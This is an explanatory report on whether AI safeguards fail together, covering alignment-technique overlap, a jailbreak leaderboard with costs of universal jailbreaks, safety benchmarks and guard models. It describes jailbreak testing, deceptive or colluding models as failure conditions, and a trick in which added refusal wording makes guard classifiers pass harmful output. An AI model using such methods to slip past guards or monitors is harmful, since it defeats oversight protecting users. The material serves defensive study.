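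The same question arises for the methods developers use to make models safe. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that has a 1% chance of failure with ten that each have a 10% chance. The ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together, which is worse than the single technique. Partial overlap can also undo most of the benefit. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a layered control system for generative AI, notes that however many layers there are, the chance that all of them fail is at least the chance of a cause that disables them all. If that chance is 1%, ten layers are no better than the single technique in Dung and Mai's example.

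Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, including a sudden jump in AI capability, models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and collusion between AI systems.

| Technique | How it works | Failure conditions that apply, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Rewards answers that another model prefers, based on written principles | 6 |
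| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgments | 6 |
| Debate | Rewards the model that wins an argument before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Alters internal patterns linked to unwanted behavior | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks among weaker models, then trains models on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

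Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have five failure conditions in common. These three also fit most easily into current training, so a developer that combines them may gain less protection than their number suggests. Six of the seven techniques share the weakness that a model may behave well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

Dung and Mai base these overlaps on argument rather than experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory. A mark in their comparison means that a technique could fail under some condition, but it doesn't show how often, and two techniques with the same mark might still fail in different cases. Some of their judgments are also unsettled. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their summary table they list it as prone to neither.

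### What variety costs

Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that diversity may not be affordable. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure conditions but the highest costs, so a company under competitive pressure would probably choose cheaper techniques that share more weaknesses.

Some variety is easy to add. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. That raised the effective number of independent copies from about 1.6 to 2.1, nearly as much as using a second model family. Diversity has similar limits in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 48 programs using 23 models and three programming languages. Diversity helped,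 but the programs still shared many failures.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* explains when a developer can get varied models from a single dataset. Some errors depend on random choices made during training. If these choices affect a model's answer more than the particular sample of data does, and most training runs would classify an input correctly, then several models trained on the same data are unlikely to all get it wrong. A developer can also split the data. Three models trained on separate samples, each with a 10% chance of misjudging an input, would all misjudge it 0.1% of the time. Each model learns from less data, but under the paper's assumptions, two models trained on separate halves can both be wrong less often than one model trained on all the data is wrong. These results cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, and the paper leaves models that share a pretrained base to future work.

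Neither method helps when the data lacks a whole kind of example. Ten guards trained on English requests might all miss the forged-prescription request in transliterated Telugu, even if each had a different random start or a separate sample. Fixing that would take new examples from people who write that way, and collecting them costs more than another training run.

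## The case for standard tools: shared safeguards can be tested, compared and repaired

People who favor standard safety tools see the cost of new examples as a reason to share. If harmful requests in transliterated Telugu are expensive to collect, the companies that need them can split the cost of collecting them once and use them to improve a guard model that they all run.

A shared tool could let its users pool their tests, let buyers compare systems on equal terms, allow one repair to reach every user, and give a safeguard to companies that could never build their own. Which of these benefits companies get depends on what they share. A common test makes systems comparable even if each company has its own classifier, but companies can pool tests and share a repair only if they run the same classifier.

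### Three thousand tests on one guard

If a guard catches all 3,000 harmful requests that testers send it, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A guard that misses a share p of such requests would catch all 3,000 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, assuming the tests are independent. This probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper bound at roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure.

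If the testers spread the same 3,000 requests across five different guards, each guard gets 600 tests and the bound for each is about 0.5%. A hospital that picks one of the five must then allow for up to 500 misses in 100,000 harmful requests, instead of 100. The testers are also less likely to find a flaw that affects one request in a thousand, which would show up 95% of the time in 3,000 tests but only 45% of the time in 600.

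The advantage is smaller for the public as a whole. If the five guards have equal numbers of users and none fails a test, the average failure rate across all five is still below about 0.1%, with the same confidence. Splitting the tests adds uncertainty only about individual guards, such as the hospital's.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a test of three thousand English requests doesn't show how often a guard misses Telugu ones. Attackers look for rare inputs that work and then reuse them, so a flaw too rare to appear in any test can still cause most of the harm.

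### Four frontier models under the same attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a leaderboard that ranks safeguards by how much it costs to break them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against the flagship models of four companies. Each attack combined jailbreak techniques from a set of 67, most of which the team had adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

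The team used language models to produce 360 harmful requests, which it then selected and reviewed, with 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on 8 requests in one area. If the attack succeeded on at least 4, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72 in that area. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

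| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. When the team compared its automated scoring with human labels on 600 answers, the scoring had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. Claude and GPT ran at a lower reasoning setting in the first screening, but that should have made them easier to break, so it does not explain their better results.

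The dollar figures depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost for Grok's weakest area, cyberattacks, at $24, averaged over all the jailbreaks found. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it works reliably. The announcement also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area, but the report's cost estimates list no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

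The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. Since no attack on Claude or GPT succeeded, FAR.AI calculated the lowest cost consistent with that result at 95% confidence. More failed attacks would have raised the figure, so it partly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did.

It also covers only the kinds of attack that FAR.AI tried, which did not include attacks that adapt to a model's answers. Those cost more but can work better against strong safeguards. By early August, a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported similar results for earlier models in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He wrote that the institute's testers had broken every system they tried, although the time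 they needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

Newer models have since replaced all four. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives November 2026 rates for chemical weapons of 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Weak safeguards and similar safeguards

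The four companies in FAR.AI's test run their own safeguards, which is roughly the variety that critics of monoculture want, but an attacker could still break Grok's for $58. When a harm requires only one compromised model, an attacker can choose the one that costs least to break. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude would therefore leave the attacker's minimum cost at $58. Bringing Grok up to Gemini's level would raise it to $278, and bringing both up to the level of the other two would raise it to over $14,000.

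For dangerous information, weak safeguards therefore currently look like a larger problem than similar safeguards. The results do not show whether the same is true for harms such as fraud, which grow with the number of systems that fail together. The safeguards on two of the four models held, so companies using those models would have stayed protected. FAR.AI did not test what would happen if all four developers used one classifier.

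FAR.AI responded to the weak models with a common minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It specifies attacks that a model should withstand and leaves the design of the safeguards to the developer. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI set the standard at a level that defenses already in use at other companies can achieve. It says that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but that failing shows a weakness that better engineering would have prevented. Governments could, for example, require the standard when they buy AI systems.

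Such a floor could still make defenses more alike. Timm and colleagues recommend the same measures to everyone, including separate filters for inputs and outputs and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal signals. They also suggest that developers could use the toolkit to generate millions of attacks for building safeguards. If they all did, classifiers with different weights would learn from the same 67 techniques and might share a weakness against a technique not on the list. FAR.AI plans to update the list, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

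The floor also cannot be guaranteed for models that attackers run themselves, because attackers can leave out any filter around the model. The models' refusal training may be weak too. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

### Scores that do not compare

FAR.AI ran its own tests partly because developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which gives buyers little help in comparing it with a competitor. Independent rankings can also disagree. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fourth for security, while 0DIN's *LLM rankings* listed it as the riskiest of 26 models, with 492 of 1,385 attacks succeeding. F5 and 0DIN are security vendors that use their own attacks and scoring rules, and a hospital choosing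 a model has no easy way to tell which ranking fits its needs.

Small choices in a benchmark's design can also decide which guard looks best. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen's guard caught more harmful prompts than any of the 13 others when the label "controversial" counted as unsafe, but it would have come tenth if the label had counted as safe. Its results also varied between public datasets. It caught every harmful prompt from HarmBench but only 55% of those from StrongREJECT. The next four guards in the ranking caught all the StrongREJECT prompts.

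Some products are hard to compare fairly because they return a decision but no score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guards, including commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon with this limitation. Without scores, researchers cannot set two guards to the same rate of false alarms and see which catches more harm. A guard may appear better only because its supplier chose a stricter threshold.

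*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found no broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently across leading models. Evaluations differed in the attackers they assumed, the number of attempts they allowed, and the judges they used. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, along with false alarms on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

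A shared test does not guarantee an equal comparison either. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines five evaluations and rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services but tests open-weight models without any safety classifier. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could get, but it does not show how safe a hospital's chatbot would be if it ran an open model behind Llama Guard.

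### AILuminate and Inspect

The most developed attempt at a common safety test is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its working group included researchers from Stanford and Columbia and experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. When the benchmark launched, the Columbia professor Camille François said it would give an "often-fractured AI safety ecosystem" a shared foundation (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of its kind. Its coauthors include Paul Röttger, whose own review had found safety testing idiosyncratic.

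AILuminate grades whole systems, overall and by type of hazard. MLCommons publishes the results for English and French and describes Chinese and Hindi support as still in development. A panel of safety classifiers judges the systems' answers. This makes grades consistent, but if the classifiers all miss the same kind of harm, every system's grade for that harm will be too high.

A companion test for jailbreaks is less mature. It measures how far a system's grade drops under attack, and MLCommons found that all 39 models did worse under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gave no system the top grade, "Excellent", and gave three the next grade, "Very Good". It withheld their names, so buyers cannot yet use the results to choose between products. The draft also covers only English and single exchanges, and MLCommons considers its error rates too high for high-stakes decisions.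 Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) criticizes AILuminate and other widely used benchmarks for relying on single exchanges, which understate the risk from attackers who keep trying.

AISI's Inspect standardizes the software for running tests and lets users choose the questions. AISI released it as open source in May 2024 and says it uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations of leading models. It also reports that governments, companies and academics worldwide use Inspect and related tools. In June 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook, which explains how its staff carry out evaluations. Two laboratories that use Inspect can repeat and compare each other's tests more easily without making their safeguards more alike, and each can still write questions that the other never thought of.

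### One repair for every user

If the hospital and the bank use the same guard, whoever finds the gap in Telugu needs to tell only one developer, and one new version can close the gap for both. Two developers need to be told if the hospital and the bank use different guards with the same gap.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how badly reporting works for jailbreaks of leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only major developers with concrete routes for reporting them. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (then called xAI) in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic require anyone reporting a chemical or biological weapons jailbreak to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which may bar the finder from warning another company with the same flaw. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows such warnings.

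One proposal is a clearinghouse that would alert all affected companies at once and give them time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. The companies would also need to agree on which flaws are urgent. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the rating resembles the severity scores for software flaws and considers how much an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, and how easy it is to use. These arrangements would let companies with different safeguards share warnings, though each would still have to make its own repair.

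Sharing a guard does not guarantee that its flaws will be repaired either. A service such as Cloudflare can replace the guard it hosts for all its customers in one step, but a hospital that downloaded its copy two years ago keeps the flaw until somebody installs a new version. A bad update would also spread as fast as a good one. Some developers also leave known flaws open. According to *Security Stress Test*, a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without changes.

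### Companies that cannot build their own

Few hospitals could assemble a thousandth of the examples that Alibaba used to train Qwen3Guard. Without a shared guard, a small company would often have no guard at all. Even if a shared guard misses 16% of harmful prompts, and misses the same ones everywhere, a company that uses it is better protected than one with no guard.

Open licenses make such protection cheap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists both sizes of the company's classifier under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Operators still need to test the classifiers, since the smaller one caught only 25% of the harmful prompts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. OpenAI's initial check of other languages covered the models' behavior in chat, not how well they apply a policy, so a hospital in India cannot use it to judge whether the classifier will recognize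 a harmful request in Telugu.

### Open to defenders and attackers

Open tools help attackers too. A forger who downloads the hospital's guard can try thousands of wordings on it in private and then send the hospital one that passes. Nobody at the hospital sees the failed attempts, which might otherwise have served as a warning.

Security engineers have long replied that attackers eventually find out how any widely used system works, so its designers do better to let friendly experts study it first. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) applies similar reasoning to Inspect, arguing that people can trust it more because independent researchers can review it.

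The argument is much weaker for guards than for ciphers. The user of a cipher can keep the key secret and change it after a leak, but a guard has no key. Its published weights determine which inputs pass, and every copy has the same weights. A company using gpt-oss-safeguard could hide its policy, but that would not hide a weakness in how the model reads Telugu. Cryptographers can also define precisely what counts as breaking a cipher, and often show that doing so is at least as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful request, and guards make mistakes even when no one attacks them. Public study can remove many of a guard's flaws, but some will remain for attackers to find.

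Openness suits testing software better, because reading Inspect's code does not help anyone get past a guard. The organizations behind common tests often publish their methods but withhold their test questions and attacks. Gray Swan withholds its questions to keep them out of models' training data. FAR.AI removed details of successful attacks from its public report and offers the full version only to governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established researchers. Private questions are the closest thing these tests have to a key, because their owner can replace them after a leak.

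## The view that models fail alike for reasons deeper than their safety tools

On a third view, the choice of safeguard has much less effect on which requests get through than supporters of either varied or standard safeguards assume. Language models learn from similar text by similar methods, so they may have the same weaknesses whatever safeguards their developers add. Some requests may also be hard for any model to judge. In either case, if the bank replaced the guard it shares with the hospital, the new guard might well miss transliterated Telugu too.

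The two explanations call for different remedies. If models fail together because they resemble one another, companies need models built differently, and a new guard model on a similar base model won't help much. If some requests are hard for every model, even a very different model would help little, and companies would do better to have people review the difficult cases. The largest studies of this question use ordinary test questions, not harmful requests.

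### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 open models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Counting only questions that both models got wrong avoids treating them as similar just because both were accurate.

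When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

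Shared origins partly explain why models make the same errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and architectures. A company that switches to another supplier's best model may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

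Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them was correct.

The multiple-choice results have a similar weakness. Many good models may independently choose a wrong answer that is nearly right, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this and that some questions may be harder than others. The measure also doesn't suit safety classifiers, because a classifier can be wrong about a harmful request only by passing it, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for classifiers is how often they are wrong about the same requests.

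### More capable models make more similar errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Models with independent errors score 0, and models that always agree score 1. The researchers' version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

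They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. They then checked whether hard questions could explain the trend, and found that similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions.

The trend was steeper among models with extra training to follow instructions, probably because developers had used similar instruction datasets. Similarity between a Falcon model and a Llama model rose from 0.04 before this training to 0.17 after it. Developers usually add refusal training at the same stage. The result therefore only partly supports the third view, since some of the similarity may come from shared datasets that developers could change.

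Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Language models label much of the training data for guards, so a guard's developer may not avoid a model's errors by using a judge from another company.

### Two unrelated models that fail together

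Neither study fully separates the effects of model similarity and item difficulty, and difficulty alone can cause many joint failures. Suppose two models that share no data or components, and do not influence each other, take a safety test in which 80% of the items are easy and 20% are hard.

| Items | Share of the test | Each model fails | Both models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
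| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Each model fails 20% of the test (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80%). Someone who knew only this figure would expect both to fail on 4% of items (20% × 20%). In fact they both fail on 13%, because most of their failures fall on the same hard items. For two models that find the same items hard, the general rule is:

chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across items

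Here the variance is 0.09, which accounts for the whole difference between 4% and 13%. The correlation between the two models' errors is 0.56, higher than the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between forecasting agents from different model families. A correlation of that size therefore does not show that models influence one another or share a component.

In this example, two identical copies would fail together on 20% of items. A company that replaced one copy with an unrelated model would cut joint failures by about a third, whereas the simple calculation gives a cut of four fifths. Ten unrelated models would still be worth having, since all ten would fail together on only about 2% of items.

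Software engineers have known that separately written programs need not fail independently since the 1980s, when Eckhardt and Lee showed it in theory. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. These shared failures often came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times.

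### Adding difficulty to the null model

To call agreement excessive, a researcher needs a null model, which is the pattern of agreement that independent systems would show. The 4% figure comes from a null model that allows only for each model's accuracy, and the 13% figure comes from one that also allows for item difficulty, meaning how hard an item is for models in general. The two unrelated models look like a monoculture under the first null model but show no excess agreement under the second.

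In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this choice matters on real data. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped develop the hiring model of monoculture.

They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 70% on an easy exam, so the theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. With language models in place of students, the formula is:

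chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The theory treats the models' answers as independent once ability and difficulty are fixed, so it serves as a null model.

The researchers then compared each actual answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with the predicted probability of a right answer. If two models keep missing the same questions that they were predicted to get right, the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain their shared errors.

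Jo and colleagues studied 72 models from HELM and 451 from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and found much more agreement than expected under null models that ignored question difficulty. When they accounted for difficulty, the excess became much smaller, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. This is compatible with the difficulty check by Goel and colleagues, which tested whether hard questions explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Jo and colleagues were measuring how much agreement remains in total after accounting for difficulty.

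*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports a similar result for 24 models. After an item-response fit, the average correlation between two models' leftover errors was −0.04. The remaining excess depended mainly on two pairs of closely related models, one in the Phi family and one in the Llama family. Dropping one model from each pair weakened the evidence of excess more than dropping any other two models.

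A null model can also account for too much agreement. Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible one can account for any pattern of agreement. For example, if each item can have its own failure probability of 0 or 1, even identical copies of a guard pass as independent. They therefore advise evaluators to use theory to decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as ordinary, then check whether their conclusion holds under several reasonable null models.

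### How a uniform population hides its monoculture

Researchers don't know in advance how difficult a question is, so they estimate it from how many models get it wrong. If all the models are alike, questions that expose a weakness they share will look hard.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by first analyzing only the OpenAI models on HELM. These models showed almost no excess agreement, even though they probably share designs and training data. The excess among them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with simpler programs that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type seemed unrelated until the researchers added other types, which made mistakes about different people.

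The small excess on HELM may therefore mean that the models are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that the whole leaderboard is too uniform to reveal what its models share. The researchers could not tell which. The evidence from the Hugging Face leaderboard was clearer. Its models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than they matched subjects such as mathematics. The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists there, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

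### Refusal as a single trait

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied item response theory to harmful requests. They gave 315 requests in 10 languages to 61 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each configuration answered every request ten times, producing 1.9 million responses in total, and GPT-5.2 judged whether they were safe. The 61 configurations came from 16 base models, each run at up to four randomness settings, so they provide less evidence than 61 independent models would.

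The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest number of underlying traits that could explain a set of correlations. They found that refusal was mainly a single trait, meaning that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses the others. To treat refusal as a single trait, they required the strongest factor to be at least 3 times as large as the second. The ratio was 7.4 on the first set of requests. On a second set it was 3.3, which they called borderline.

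They interpret this as a sign that a model refuses different kinds of harmful requests through one shared mechanism. If so, a jailbreak that disables the mechanism could stop the hospital's chatbot from refusing requests about weapons, drugs and fraud all at once. That would be a common cause of failure within one model, but it would not show that the hospital's model and the bank's share a cause of failure.

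The models also did worst in different languages. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek, while OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Replacing one model with another could therefore change both how often a chatbot fails and the language in which it fails most.

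Another test in the study better supports the idea of shared difficulty. The researchers left out one company's models and predicted their failures from how often the other companies' models had failed on the same request in the same language. Given one safe and one unsafe response, this method would rate the unsafe one as riskier about 86% of the time. Some requests are therefore hard for models from several companies, though the result doesn't show why.

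Some apparent model failures come from errors in the test. A request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up, and the judge marked 57% of the responses as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the requests that seemed unusually hard in one language. Without native speakers to check them, these errors could have been mistaken for weaknesses that the models shared.

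### Where difficulty comes from

People who favor diversity can reply that shared data may itself cause the difficulty. If every developer's training set lacks transliterated Telugu, requests written that way will be hard for every model, even though people who write Telugu this way read them easily. Under a null model that accounts for difficulty, the joint failures then look ordinary, but they have a common cause that developers could remove.

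Comparisons between models and people give this reply some support. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known. The questions the models got wrong were only weakly related to the ones students found hard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of automated short-answer grading, found that language models can struggle with items on which human graders agree, partly because of children's spelling and the way models split text into tokens. Models can share such difficulties even when their developers used different safety data.

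Other evidence suggests that people and models do find some of the same things hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, the model Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct, but only 18% of those for which all three were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the second group, so puzzles that are hard for people are not hard for every model. None of these comparisons involved harmful requests.

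Counting joint failures cannot show where the difficulty comes from, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds a manual search for common faults to its statistical tests. Developers of guards could go further with an experiment, such as adding Telugu examples to a guard's training data. If the guard then handles Telugu requests easily, its original data was at least part of the problem.

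The answer affects how much a company gains from variety. In the worked example, the same 20% of items were hard for both models. If a different 20% were hard for the second model, with the same failure rates, both models would fail on only about 1.8% of items, less than half the rate expected if their failures were independent. A new guard therefore helps the bank much more if its developer trained it on the kinds of request that the old one misses.

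## Whether shared training data gives safeguards the same blind spots

If many guards learn the same mistake from the few datasets they share, the bank gains little by switching between them. Researchers have found several errors in guards and chatbots that match flaws in their training data. Fewer experiments have shown that the data caused the errors, and even fewer have tested whether two systems trained on the same data fail on the same inputs.

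### Refusals that are always labeled harmless

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It audits WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the training set for a family of guards called GuardReasoner. Both datasets have separate labels for whether each response is harmful and whether it refuses the request.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
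|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labeled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labeled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A response can contain both a refusal and harmful content. For example, a hospital's chatbot might apologize, say it can't help, and then explain how to forge a prescription. WildGuardMix has no examples of this kind, and in GR-Train only 0.6% of refusals have a harmful label. A guard can therefore do well on this data by treating any response that contains refusal language as safe.

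The imbalance probably comes from how developers collect examples. They often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training.

### Flip rates in nine guards

Feng and colleagues tested whether guards had learned this shortcut. They ran nine guards from six families on 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest and 394 from the Aegis 2.0 test set. They added a short refusal to each response without changing the harmful content. They used three refusals, plus three control sentences that refused nothing, such as an unrelated fact.

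The table gives flip rates on WildGuardTest when a sentence is added to the start of the response. The flip rate is the share of all harmful responses that a guard flagged at first but passed with at least one of the three sentences added. The numbers in the guards' names are their sizes in billions of weights.

| Guard | Training data | Flip rate, refusals | Flip rate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
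| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not fully disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not fully disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
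| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard had flagged 67% of the harmful responses before the refusals were added, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The control sentences reversed almost none, which rules out extra text as the explanation. More complete refusals had a larger effect, and the effect persisted when the refusal came in the middle or at the end. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, refusals at the end flipped 59% of WildGuard's verdicts.

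For the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0, refusals did little more damage than the controls. NVIDIA had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses to that dataset, including plain refusals, offers of other help, explanations of the possible harm, and attempts to redirect the conversation. Training on this variety may make a guard rely less on the wording of a refusal.

### A repair for each guard

Feng and colleagues then repaired seven of the guards without retraining them, leaving out the two trained on Aegis 2.0 because they had little to fix. They searched each guard for the internal components that matter most when a refusal flips its verdict. For most guards, the search used 300 such flips and 150 ordinary responses on which the guard's behavior should stay the same. They then permanently switched off the components they found, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total.

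The mean flip rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's own rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The average F1 score on unmodified responses barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0. The search had used only refusals at the start of a response, but the repair also worked for most guards when the refusal came later, and on a third dataset, BeaverTails. It worked less well for GuardReasoner 1B, which still had a flip rate of 11.7%.

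Each guard had to be repaired separately, and each repair took a few hours on one graphics processor. Repairing WildGuard would not help a bank that uses GuardReasoner, even though the two guards have the same flaw.

### Whether the labels cause the flaw

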